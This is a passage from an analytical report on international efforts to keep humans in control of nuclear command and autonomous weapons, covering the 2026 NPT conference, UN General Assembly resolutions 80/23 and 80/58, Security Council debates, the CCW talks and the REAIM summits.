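The dispute over a treaty to ban the production of material for nuclear bombs shows why a member might withhold consent. In 2009 the conference adopted a programme that included negotiations on such a treaty, but Pakistan then blocked its implementation. Pakistan objects that a ban on future production would leave India with a larger stockpile, and it wants the treaty to cover existing stocks, which several nuclear powers reject. The five-power group supports negotiations, but in a position published by Hiroshima for Peace it wants them held in this conference and "on a consensus basis", which preserves every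 member's veto, including Pakistan's.

### Does the treaty need agreed documents?

Defenders of the NPT's record point out that failed conferences do not change the law. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded reporters in May that all the treaty's obligations remain in force. The IAEA continues its inspections whether or not diplomats agree on a text. Only four of the eleven conferences, those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, have produced an agreed final document, yet far fewer states have nuclear weapons than experts feared in the 1960s.

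Agreed documents have also achieved less than they promised. The five nuclear powers have not carried out their undertaking of 2000, and the Middle East is no closer to the zone promised in 1995. Adopting the final draft of 2026 might even have set the treaty back, because it only "recalled" commitments that earlier texts had reaffirmed and tied disarmament more loosely to any date. The conference did not adopt it, so the stronger wording of 2010 remains the last text that all parties agreed on.

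Elbahtimy finds this comfort misguided. He argues that a treaty draws strength from its political authority and its members' willingness to invest in it, and that three failures in a row, which had never happened before, show that the parties no longer agree on what the treaty is for. The American delegate's remark that "this is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty" supports his argument, since Article VI is part of the bargain. Sethi and Samudra add the more practical danger that if nuclear-armed states attack countries without nuclear weapons and do not disarm, those countries will reconsider whether membership keeps them safe.

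Both views can be right, because they concern different periods. The inspections and legal duties would probably survive another failed conference, as they have survived seven. The political damage is slower and would become visible only if a government decided to leave the treaty. So far, only North Korea has announced that it was leaving. A weak conference document would have done little to prevent withdrawals, and less than actual restraint by the five nuclear-weapon states or a credible response to attacks on safeguarded facilities.

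The conference failed to adopt its final draft, but adopting it would have achieved almost nothing on AI in nuclear command because the draft no longer mentioned human control. The parties can raise the issue again at the preparatory meeting in 2028, but their next chance to put it in a conference document is in 2031.

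## Votes in the UN General Assembly and debates in the Security Council

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 80/23, which demanded human control of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Almost six months later, the NPT conference failed to agree on the same principle. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution, and the Assembly cannot oblige them to follow it. The Security Council can impose binding obligations, but each of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT holds a veto there, and the Council's three main debates on AI between 2023 and 2025 did not lead to a resolution.

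### How a draft reaches the Assembly

Disarmament texts begin in the First Committee, one of the Assembly's six main committees. All 193 UN members sit on it, and it meets in New York in October and early November. One or more states write a draft, show it to other delegations, revise it and look for co-sponsors. Mexico began this work on resolution 80/23 in July 2025 and presented the text on 30 October, according to the UN's *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. Mexico assured the committee that the text would cost nothing and set up no new process, which removed two easy grounds for objection in a year when the UN was short of money.

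At the same meeting, the chair explained that delegations first introduce their drafts and make general comments. Delegations may explain their votes for up to five minutes, before or after the voting, but sponsors may not explain votes on their own drafts. Any delegation can request a recorded vote on a whole text or on a single paragraph, so a state can oppose one passage and still support the rest. Delegations made 160 such requests in 2025, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

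The committee approved Mexico's draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and recommended it to the full Assembly. The same governments vote in both bodies, so the result rarely changes much. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with the Central African Republic joining the original opponents: Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Abstentions do not count as votes, so the resolution received 93 per cent of the votes cast, although 61 per cent of the UN's members voted for it.

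### What a majority can achieve

The Assembly has power over its own work. It can order a report from the Secretary-General, convene a meeting or put a subject on its next agenda, and no state can veto these decisions. It can also ask the International Court of Justice for a legal opinion. In 1994 it asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful, although several nuclear powers voted against the request.

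The court's 1996 answer also showed the limits of a majority vote. The judges accepted that Assembly resolutions can be evidence of customary law, which binds states because they generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it. But so many states had voted against the resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal, or abstained, that the resolutions did not prove such a belief. By that standard, resolution 80/23 also proves little, because every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

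The resolution also creates political pressure. Analysts at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, think it creates some expectations of responsible conduct in a field that governments have kept secret. Diplomats can now quote the resolution and ask a nuclear-armed government why it has not done what 118 others requested.

A vote can also start a process that its opponents cannot stop. The 2017 nuclear ban treaty began with an Assembly vote in December 2016 to open negotiations. This helps explain why governments sometimes strongly oppose non-binding resolutions.

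### Resolution 80/23 clause by clause

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has nine introductory paragraphs and four operative ones. The introduction warns that AI could distort the information leaders rely on and shorten the time they have to respond. It adds that technical weaknesses such as malfunction, intrusion and biased training data could lead to the "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons".

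Two of the resolution's introductory paragraphs cite earlier affirmations by nuclear powers. One notes the statement on "the decision to use nuclear weapons" that the United States and China affirmed in Lima in 2024, and urges other states to make similar declarations. The other notes the French and British policy of keeping human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The United States made the same promise in the 2022 working paper, but the resolution attributes it only to France and Britain. The resolution cites no affirmation by Russia or by the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT.

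In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, until the weapons are eliminated. This is much wider than the Lima sentence because it covers the radars and radio links as well as the launch decision. The resolution does not define control or oversight, so it is unclear, for example, whether an officer who watches a screen and could intervene would be enough. The Security Council uses "demands" in binding decisions, but the word has no legal force in an Assembly resolution.

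The second paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this control and stating that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Operationalizing the control would take more than a statement of principle. A government might have to explain, for instance, who checks an AI-generated warning before it reaches the president. The paragraph also asks these states to inform relevant forums about their measures, but voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so each could withhold almost anything.

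It is also somewhat unclear which states this request covers. "Nuclear-weapon States" is the NPT's term for the five powers it recognises, so on a strict reading India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not asked to publish anything, although the demand in the first paragraph applies to them too.

The third paragraph calls on states to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament bodies and at meetings of treaty parties. The NPT conference of 2026 was the next large meeting of this kind. The fourth paragraph puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which began in September 2026. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the committee, reports in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) that 104 states supported the fourth paragraph in a separate vote, 8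 opposed it and 44 abstained.

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The table compares the nine states' votes on resolution 80/23 with their votes on resolution 80/58, a broader text on military AI that the Assembly adopted the same day.

| State | 80/23, AI in nuclear command | 80/58, military AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against |
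| North Korea | Against | Against |
| France | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| United Kingdom | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| China | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| India | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |

Russia argued that it was premature for the Assembly to discuss AI in nuclear command before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. This argument has some merit, since only those states know how their systems work. But at the NPT conference the following May, Russia called language on human control unnecessary, which suggests that timing was not its only concern. RSIS reports that China's reasons for abstaining were similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states.

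Pakistan objected that the resolution left out risks that AI creates for nuclear stability outside command systems. This is a strong objection, because AI that helps an enemy find hidden missiles could be as dangerous as AI in an early-warning centre. Pakistan also said the resolution did not account for how much states differ in running their command systems and in what they disclose about them. This matters most to countries with small arsenals, which have more to lose if an adversary learns how they protect and launch their weapons.

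India also explained its abstention. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by two analysts in India, finds little sign that the country will automate its nuclear command soon, because political leaders keep tight control of the weapons. India told the First Committee in October 2025 that human judgement and oversight are essential in military AI. However, the analysts argue that India must keep pace with two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, and cannot commit to a rigid doctrine. Reaching Critical Will does not list Israel or North Korea among the states that explained their votes.

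Supporters of the resolution also criticized it. According to the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt objected to the word "possible" in the title because it considers the risks real. It also regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition on disarmament, only for the nuclear-weapon states to "turn their back" anyway. Switzerland, by contrast, praised Mexico for making the text more balanced. It voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph about technical weaknesses, which it thought confused general computer faults with faults specific to AI. Mexico's concessions therefore seem to have helped with states in the middle, but they did not win over any nuclear-armed states.

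### Why France and Britain opposed it

France and the United Kingdom voted against a resolution that quotes their own policy, although it apparently does so with approval. RSIS reports that they and the United States said they could not support it because it did not reflect the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command.

The resolution has a paragraph on opportunities, but it concerns the use of AI to verify disarmament, and the resolution does not mention that AI might improve early warning. A system that recognised false alarms better than people do could make an accidental war less likely. Among states without nuclear weapons, Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and Switzerland said the text could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

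It is still a rather weak reason for voting no, since Japan had the same complaint and only abstained. The resolution does not ban AI from any system, so the three governments could also have accepted the demand in its first paragraph without giving up early-warning AI. The French and British promise is not much narrower than the Assembly's demand, because "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision would include most of what a nuclear command system does.

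The more important difference is probably who controls the commitment. France and Britain wrote their own promise, can interpret it themselves and do not have to prove that they are keeping it. Under the resolution, other states would set the standard, ask for published details and return to the subject at the Assembly's next session. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating such expectations, and the Observer Research Foundation also thinks they were avoiding future constraints. The nuclear ban treaty had given France and Britain reason to take a first step toward such constraints seriously.

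Critics can fairly reply that a promise is worth less if nobody may ask about it. Mexico's text left the two governments free to decide what to disclose, so voting for it would have had little downside for them. Abstaining would have had even less, and would have avoided the odd result that the record shows two of the clearest supporters of human control opposing a demand for it.

### The broader resolutions on military AI

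The Assembly first took up military AI in resolution 79/239, led by the Netherlands and South Korea and adopted on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI systems at every stage from design to retirement. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the opportunities and dangers of military AI, excluding lethal autonomous weapons. The United States voted for the resolution, while Russia and North Korea voted against it. Russia has long held that the CCW's expert group is the right place for such discussions and that opening new forums divides the work.

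The resulting report, the UN's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), reproduces submissions from 31 states, including all nine nuclear-armed states except the United States and North Korea. Governments saw speed as a main advantage of AI but also worried that faster operations would leave less time for decisions. Several said better awareness of a situation could help calm a conflict. Several also stressed human control over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, and were concerned about putting AI into nuclear command. Mexico began consulting on its separate nuclear text the month after the report came out.

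The Netherlands and South Korea put forward another resolution, 80/58, in 2025. It passed by 163 votes to 5 in committee and 167 to 5 in the Assembly, with 5 abstentions each time. It had much more support than the nuclear text and about as much as a resolution on autonomous weapons that passed on the same day by 164 votes to 6. The biggest change was that the United States now voted no, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

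In *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, Bjertén and Varella (2025) quote American diplomats as saying that the text could lead towards a global regime of "centralised control over a critical technology". The diplomats also warned that settling AI's future through the UN would hold back innovation and amount to "a gross violation of national sovereignty". In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) connects the vote to President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI.

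Resolution 80/58 contains no such control. Its main practical result was a plan for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The United States objected to where such discussions might lead, and the ban treaty shows that this worry has some basis. Ten months later the administration agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with China, so it did not reject every agreement on AI. Unlike a UN process, a dialogue between two governments lets Washington choose the subjects and stop whenever it wants.

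States at the Geneva exchange were to discuss the Secretary-General's report, including opportunities and challenges, proposals for rules and possible next steps, but they had no authority to negotiate. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was to write a summary for the Assembly's autumn session. Because the summary did not need every government's approval, no state could block it by refusing consensus, but it also would not be evidence that governments had agreed on anything.

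Both subjects were due back before the First Committee in autumn 2026. Delegates also discussed them outside the formal meetings, including at an event on 14 October held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), and Sweden's UN mission on how military AI could escalate a conflict to nuclear use. The speakers, who included a UN disarmament official, discussed whether existing ways of reducing nuclear risk would be enough. An agenda item allows debate, but another resolution requires a sponsor to table a new draft. Support for any such draft can be compared with the 2025 votes. The clearest sign of progress on the nuclear text would be a first vote in favour from a nuclear-armed state.

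The two powers did not line up this way in a November 2026 vote on civilian AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a Russian-backed draft, which left out military uses, passed in another committee by only 79 votes to 57 over American and European objections. Russia therefore seems to resist UN discussion of AI most strongly where weapons are concerned.

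### The Security Council

The Security Council has 15 members, five permanent and ten serving two-year terms. A substantive resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, but the veto does not apply to procedural questions such as whether to discuss a subject. The presidency passes to a different member each month, and governments use their turn to promote topics they care about. It is therefore fairly easy to hold a debate on AI but very hard to turn it into a decision.

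Britain held the Security Council's first formal debate on AI on 18 July 2023. Secretary-General António Guterres warned about the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was among the briefers. Russia questioned whether the Council should deal with AI before experts had studied it elsewhere. The United States organised another debate in December 2024, during its own presidency.

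South Korea held a third Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025. Klare reports that Guterres told the members, "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm." Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the same meeting that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Six weeks later, American diplomats used nearly the same words to explain their vote in the First Committee. The debate had at least given other governments early warning of the change in American policy.

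The Security Council is unlikely to make a binding decision on AI in nuclear command because any of the five nuclear-weapon states could veto it, and four of them voted against a non-binding text on the same subject. All five would also have to accept that the Council could judge their compliance, although each could veto any action against itself.

Even if the five permanent members broadly agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, they might not be able to pass a Security Council resolution about it. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a resolution urging states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids states to place nuclear weapons there, a rule Russia had accepted decades earlier. Thirteen members voted for the resolution and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, arguing that it should also cover other weapons in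 space.

The permanent members find it easier to impose duties on others than on themselves. In 2004, the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. A similar resolution on dangerous AI models seems more plausible than one on nuclear command, because the permanent members would be acting mainly against groups that threaten all of them. The American and Chinese governments have both shown interest in preventing the misuse of AI. But they would still have to agree on which models are dangerous, and the United States, which currently objects to control by international bodies, would probably object to this as well.

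### Whether opposed votes shape later texts

The 2026 NPT conference was an early test of resolution 80/23. The Assembly had asked meetings of treaty parties to take up human control, and the conference president included it in his first three drafts before dropping it. The resolution may have helped get it into those drafts, because many of the same delegations had debated the subject a few months earlier. But the subject was already becoming more prominent, and the Lima statement alone might have been enough to get it raised.

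The resolution had less visible influence on the wording. The conference president did not adopt the Assembly's phrase, "human control and oversight", or apply it to whole command systems. His second draft used "control and involvement", as France, Britain and the United States had in 2022. Like the Lima sentence, it covered only decisions on use. Because he needed consensus, he had good reason to borrow wording from the states most likely to refuse.

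The United States and Russia also used their national reports to the conference to describe the human role in their nuclear decisions. Both had voted against the resolution, which urged nuclear-weapon states to publish such policies. The Assembly deserves little credit, however, because the American promise dates from 2022 and neither country's statement explains in detail how it would apply to AI.

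Older resolutions show how much their effect depends on support from the states concerned. In 1963 the Assembly called on all states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the call, and it became a binding rule in the Outer Space Treaty four years later. By contrast, India has sponsored a resolution since the 1980s asking the Conference on Disarmament to negotiate a convention against the use of nuclear weapons. The Assembly passed it again in 2025, by 116 votes to 50, but the Conference has never begun the negotiations.

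Resolution 80/23 could follow either example. A future sponsor might make it harder to oppose by using only language that the nuclear powers have already published and by acknowledging that AI could improve early warning. France and Britain would then find it awkward to vote against their own policy. Some current supporters would dislike these changes, because they would weaken the link to disarmament and treat AI in nuclear command as partly beneficial. But 118 votes are far more than a resolution needs to pass, so the sponsor could give up some of them to win the first vote in favor from a nuclear-armed state.

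## Talks on autonomous weapons and the summits on military AI

The General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons every year, but it has left the drafting of rules to the parties to the CCW in Geneva, who decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, those parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not settle whether it will be legally binding. At the REAIM summits on military AI, the organisers prepare a text that any willing government can endorse. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's text in 2023. Only 35 endorsed the third summit's text in February 2026, and the United States and China did not.

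### The expert group and its mandate

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has five protocols, on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea is a party. The parties began discussing autonomous weapons informally in 2014, and in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any party can attend. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

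In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same draft as governments that did not. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, includes an account by the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The group met for 30 days over three years, while he revised a "rolling text" and consulted governments between sessions.

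According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, the 2025 annual meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) shrank from three days to one. Delegates skipped the general debate, scheduled the 2026 sessions of the expert group on autonomous weapons, and finished in 31 minutes.

### What the draft elements would require

The 18 December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the target parameters beforehand. The description would therefore cover a drone sent to find and attack any tank in a given valley, but not a drone whose pilot picks each target.

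The draft bans the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. This includes weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. Other autonomous weapons would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To provide it, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that a system can't significantly change its own mission without a human, for instance by learning during the operation, and that someone can deactivate it in time. The draft also includes legal reviews, realistic testing and steps against automation bias.

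The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, thought a later version, from July 2026, was good enough to start negotiations but left out two important rules. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The second rule would exclude, for example, a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but it may be back in civilian service when the weapon strikes.

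The group adopted its final report in early September, after further cuts. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on the cuts. The report kept the description of autonomous weapons and the need for human control and judgement. It dropped the references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC had asked governments to keep the last four because a commander can hardly limit the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably.

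The scope also narrowed from international law in general to international humanitarian law. This is defensible because the CCW deals with weapons in armed conflict, but it leaves out police and border forces, which human rights law governs. At the preparatory meeting, France listed limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission among the elements still missing. That gap seems especially serious, because approving a mission gives a commander little control if the system can change it afterwards.

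Governments judged the result differently. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States called the report "a collective success" and pointed out that the group had long been unable to agree on a description of these weapons.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding protocol. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70 of 128). By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, put the number at 98, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The second count also includes states that were only open to negotiating.

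Russia had explained its opposition at the preparatory meeting. It argued that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It expected autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

Russia's point about reducing harm is a reasonable objection to a complete ban, since a precise weapon may kill fewer civilians than an imprecise one. It is weaker against the draft elements, which would allow most autonomous weapons under conditions. Specific rules can still be useful when general ones exist. The laws of war already forbade unnecessary suffering when the CCW's parties banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, and Russia joined that ban.

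The United States preferred voluntary norms. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review a weapon they have modified. The delegate suggested a mandate of several years with more sessions each year, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges on national practice. India also wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technologies. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

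Russia blocked the agenda on the conference's first day, Monday 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal changed over the rest of the week. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but quotes the successive wordings.

| Time | What the parties would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
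| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The majority kept making concessions because otherwise there would have been no mandate. The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it becomes a protocol or a non-binding framework.

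The switch from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the attention it received suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later this led to a binding treaty. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" and leaving the legal form open are more damaging, because the group could now spend two years writing a guide to existing law and still fulfil its mandate.

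Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Swiss have a point, since the group previously worked only on elements of an instrument and now has to produce the instrument itself. But Russia and the United States can block a protocol in 2028 as easily as they did in 2026.

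The outcome also ended any hope of meeting Secretary-General Guterres's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement. In den Bosch had already said in March that governments would realistically miss it, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. After the conference, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

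### What the Assembly's votes measure

The Assembly's annual resolution on autonomous weapons, led by Austria, has far more support than any proposal in Geneva. The First Committee passed it in 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The 2025 vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In 2026, 163 states were in favour, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has therefore stayed high and roughly level.

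The 2025 text asked the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation" but did not open negotiations, so these votes do not show that 163 governments want a treaty. It encouraged governments to hold "further exchanges" but did not renew the informal consultations in New York that 96 states had attended that May. Stop Killer Robots called this extremely disappointing. The sponsors were trying to support the talks in Geneva without competing with them, and the modest wording helped keep a large majority.

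Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the only states that voted against the 2024 resolution in the full Assembly. The United States joined the opponents in 2025. China, India and Israel abstained in 2024, as did Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. Russia's neighbours have little sympathy for its diplomacy, but they may need autonomous weapons to defend themselves against Russia. Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish its attack alone is much harder to stop.

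### Landmines, cluster munitions and a treaty outside the CCW

Governments can get a stronger treaty by negotiating outside the CCW, as they did with the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to sign a ban on antipersonnel mines by the end of 1997. The United States joined the treaty conference in Oslo and asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula. The other governments could refuse because the conference required only a two-thirds majority. Under a consensus rule, they would have had to grant the exception or go without a treaty. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the ban without the United States.

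The CCW's review conference of November 2006 did not agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, so Norway announced its own talks. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 governments adopted a ban. The United States had opposed CCW negotiations in 2006 but supported them from June 2007, after Norway's talks had begun. The CCW negotiations collapsed in 2011 because many supporters of the ban would not accept a weaker protocol that permitted weapons they had outlawed.

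The two bans influenced some governments that never joined. The United States, for example, almost stopped using antipersonnel mines after 1991 and later restricted them by national policy. But it sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024, and Russia has used both heavily there. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the mine treaty, saying they need mines to deter a Russian attack.

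Campaigners want to take the same route for autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued before the conference that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum. States that support a treaty could ask the General Assembly to convene a treaty conference by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban, or one of them could invite the others, as Canada did.

In September, Panama mentioned another option, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol at any time. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough if they were all willing to use this procedure. However, under Article 8 the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which in practice means by consensus. The parties could therefore start negotiations without consensus on a mandate, but opponents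 could still block the protocol.

Some governments would hesitate to move the talks outside the convention. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against such a move. South Korea and India warned that separate processes could produce competing rules. Russia again opposed using another forum, an easy position for it to take because it can block agreement within the convention.

The comparison with mines also has limits. Mines were old, cheap weapons that most large armies could do without, and campaigners could show the injuries they caused. Armed forces expect autonomous weapons to become more important, and according to the Associated Press, activists say the weapons have so far appeared only in selected cases. Governments would be giving up more, and they would have less evidence of harm to persuade their voters.

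### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which cover all military uses of AI, from logistics to targeting. Ministers, military officers, companies and researchers attend. The summits produce political declarations, and no government can block one by refusing to endorse it.

| Summit | Outcome | Support | Main absences and refusals | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
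| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 governments, including the United States and China | Israel and India did not endorse it; the hosts did not invite Russia | No commitment |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 governments, including the United States | China attended but did not endorse it; the hosts did not invite Russia | Human control and involvement |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Declaration of 20 principles | 35 of the 85 governments present | The United States and China | Press reports mention none |

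The Call to Action mostly invited governments to develop national policies for responsible military AI. The Blueprint went further. Its best-known clause repeated the promise France, Britain and the United States made in 2022 to maintain human control and involvement in informing and executing decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. All three countries endorsed that promise again in Seoul.

China gave no detailed reason for staying out of the Blueprint. It does not seem to have rejected human control altogether, because two months later Xi affirmed the narrower sentence with Biden in Lima. China may have disliked the reference to actions that inform a decision, or it may have preferred to settle the matter with the United States. Either way, China made a commitment in a bilateral meeting that it had not made at a summit of more than 90 governments.

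It is unclear whether the A Coruña text kept the nuclear clause. Reuters reported that the principles affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. The report did not mention nuclear weapons, which suggests that the organisers dropped the clause or gave it less prominence. This makes little practical difference, because France and Britain were the only signatories among the five nuclear-weapon states and both already had the same policy. Even if the clause remains, it no longer has American support.

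Several things may explain why the number of signatories fell by almost half. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Delegates also mentioned strained relations between the United States and Europe. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries move ahead. The American refusal also fits the Trump administration's wider policy, since the United States had voted against the Assembly's resolution on military AI three months earlier.

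### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States used the Hague summit to present its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The first version, from February 2023, included a promise of human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. After consulting other governments, the United States published a revised version that November without this promise, which had been the only passage on nuclear command. Removing it probably made it easier for more states to join.

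The remaining measures are fairly practical. Governments that endorse the declaration should put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses of AI, review weapons for legality, train operators to recognise automation bias, and test systems throughout their working lives. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. Many of these measures resemble the draft elements in Geneva, though the declaration covers military AI in general.

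By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. Most were American allies and partners, and neither Russia nor China was among them. The participants met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups to compare how they carried out the measures. The declaration has no secretariat and relies on the United States to organise its meetings. There is little public sign of activity since Trump returned to office, though his administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn the declaration. It seems dormant, but its members can still follow the measures without American leadership.

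### What consensus buys and what it costs

The CCW's main achievement is that Russia, the United States, China and India accepted the same description of autonomous weapons and the same general need for human control, whereas no REAIM text has Russia's support. To reach that agreement, the parties gave up detailed safeguards that most of them wanted and any promise that the result will bind them.

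The voluntary texts only partly support the idea that smaller groups write stronger rules. REAIM's declarations became more specific as China and then the United States dropped out, but they remained non-binding. The wording alone cannot explain the American absence, because the United States changed its policy on international AI texts after Trump took office. A less specific declaration in A Coruña might have attracted more small and medium-sized states without bringing the United States back. The bans on mines and cluster munitions are much better evidence that voluntary groups can write strong rules, since their members accepted legal duties that the CCW would not impose.

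The value of a treaty without the main military powers depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. If 90 governments agreed never to let autonomous weapons target people, they would protect some civilians and soldiers even if Russia and the United States refused to join. They might also make it harder for companies to sell such weapons. But the treaty would do little to stop the autonomous systems of two nuclear powers from misreading each other in a crisis, because neither power would be a member. A weaker agreement that both powers accepted could do more to reduce that danger, provided they changed how they operate their weapons.

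Supporters of a treaty could take part in the expert group in 2027 while preparing talks elsewhere. The American change of position on cluster munitions in 2007 suggests that outside pressure can make a reluctant power more willing to negotiate in the CCW. However, Russia could use a rival process as a reason to stop cooperating in Geneva. If the group reaches the middle of its mandate without agreeing on any new limits, the treaty's supporters would have little to lose by starting talks elsewhere.

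## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi and the Paris Call

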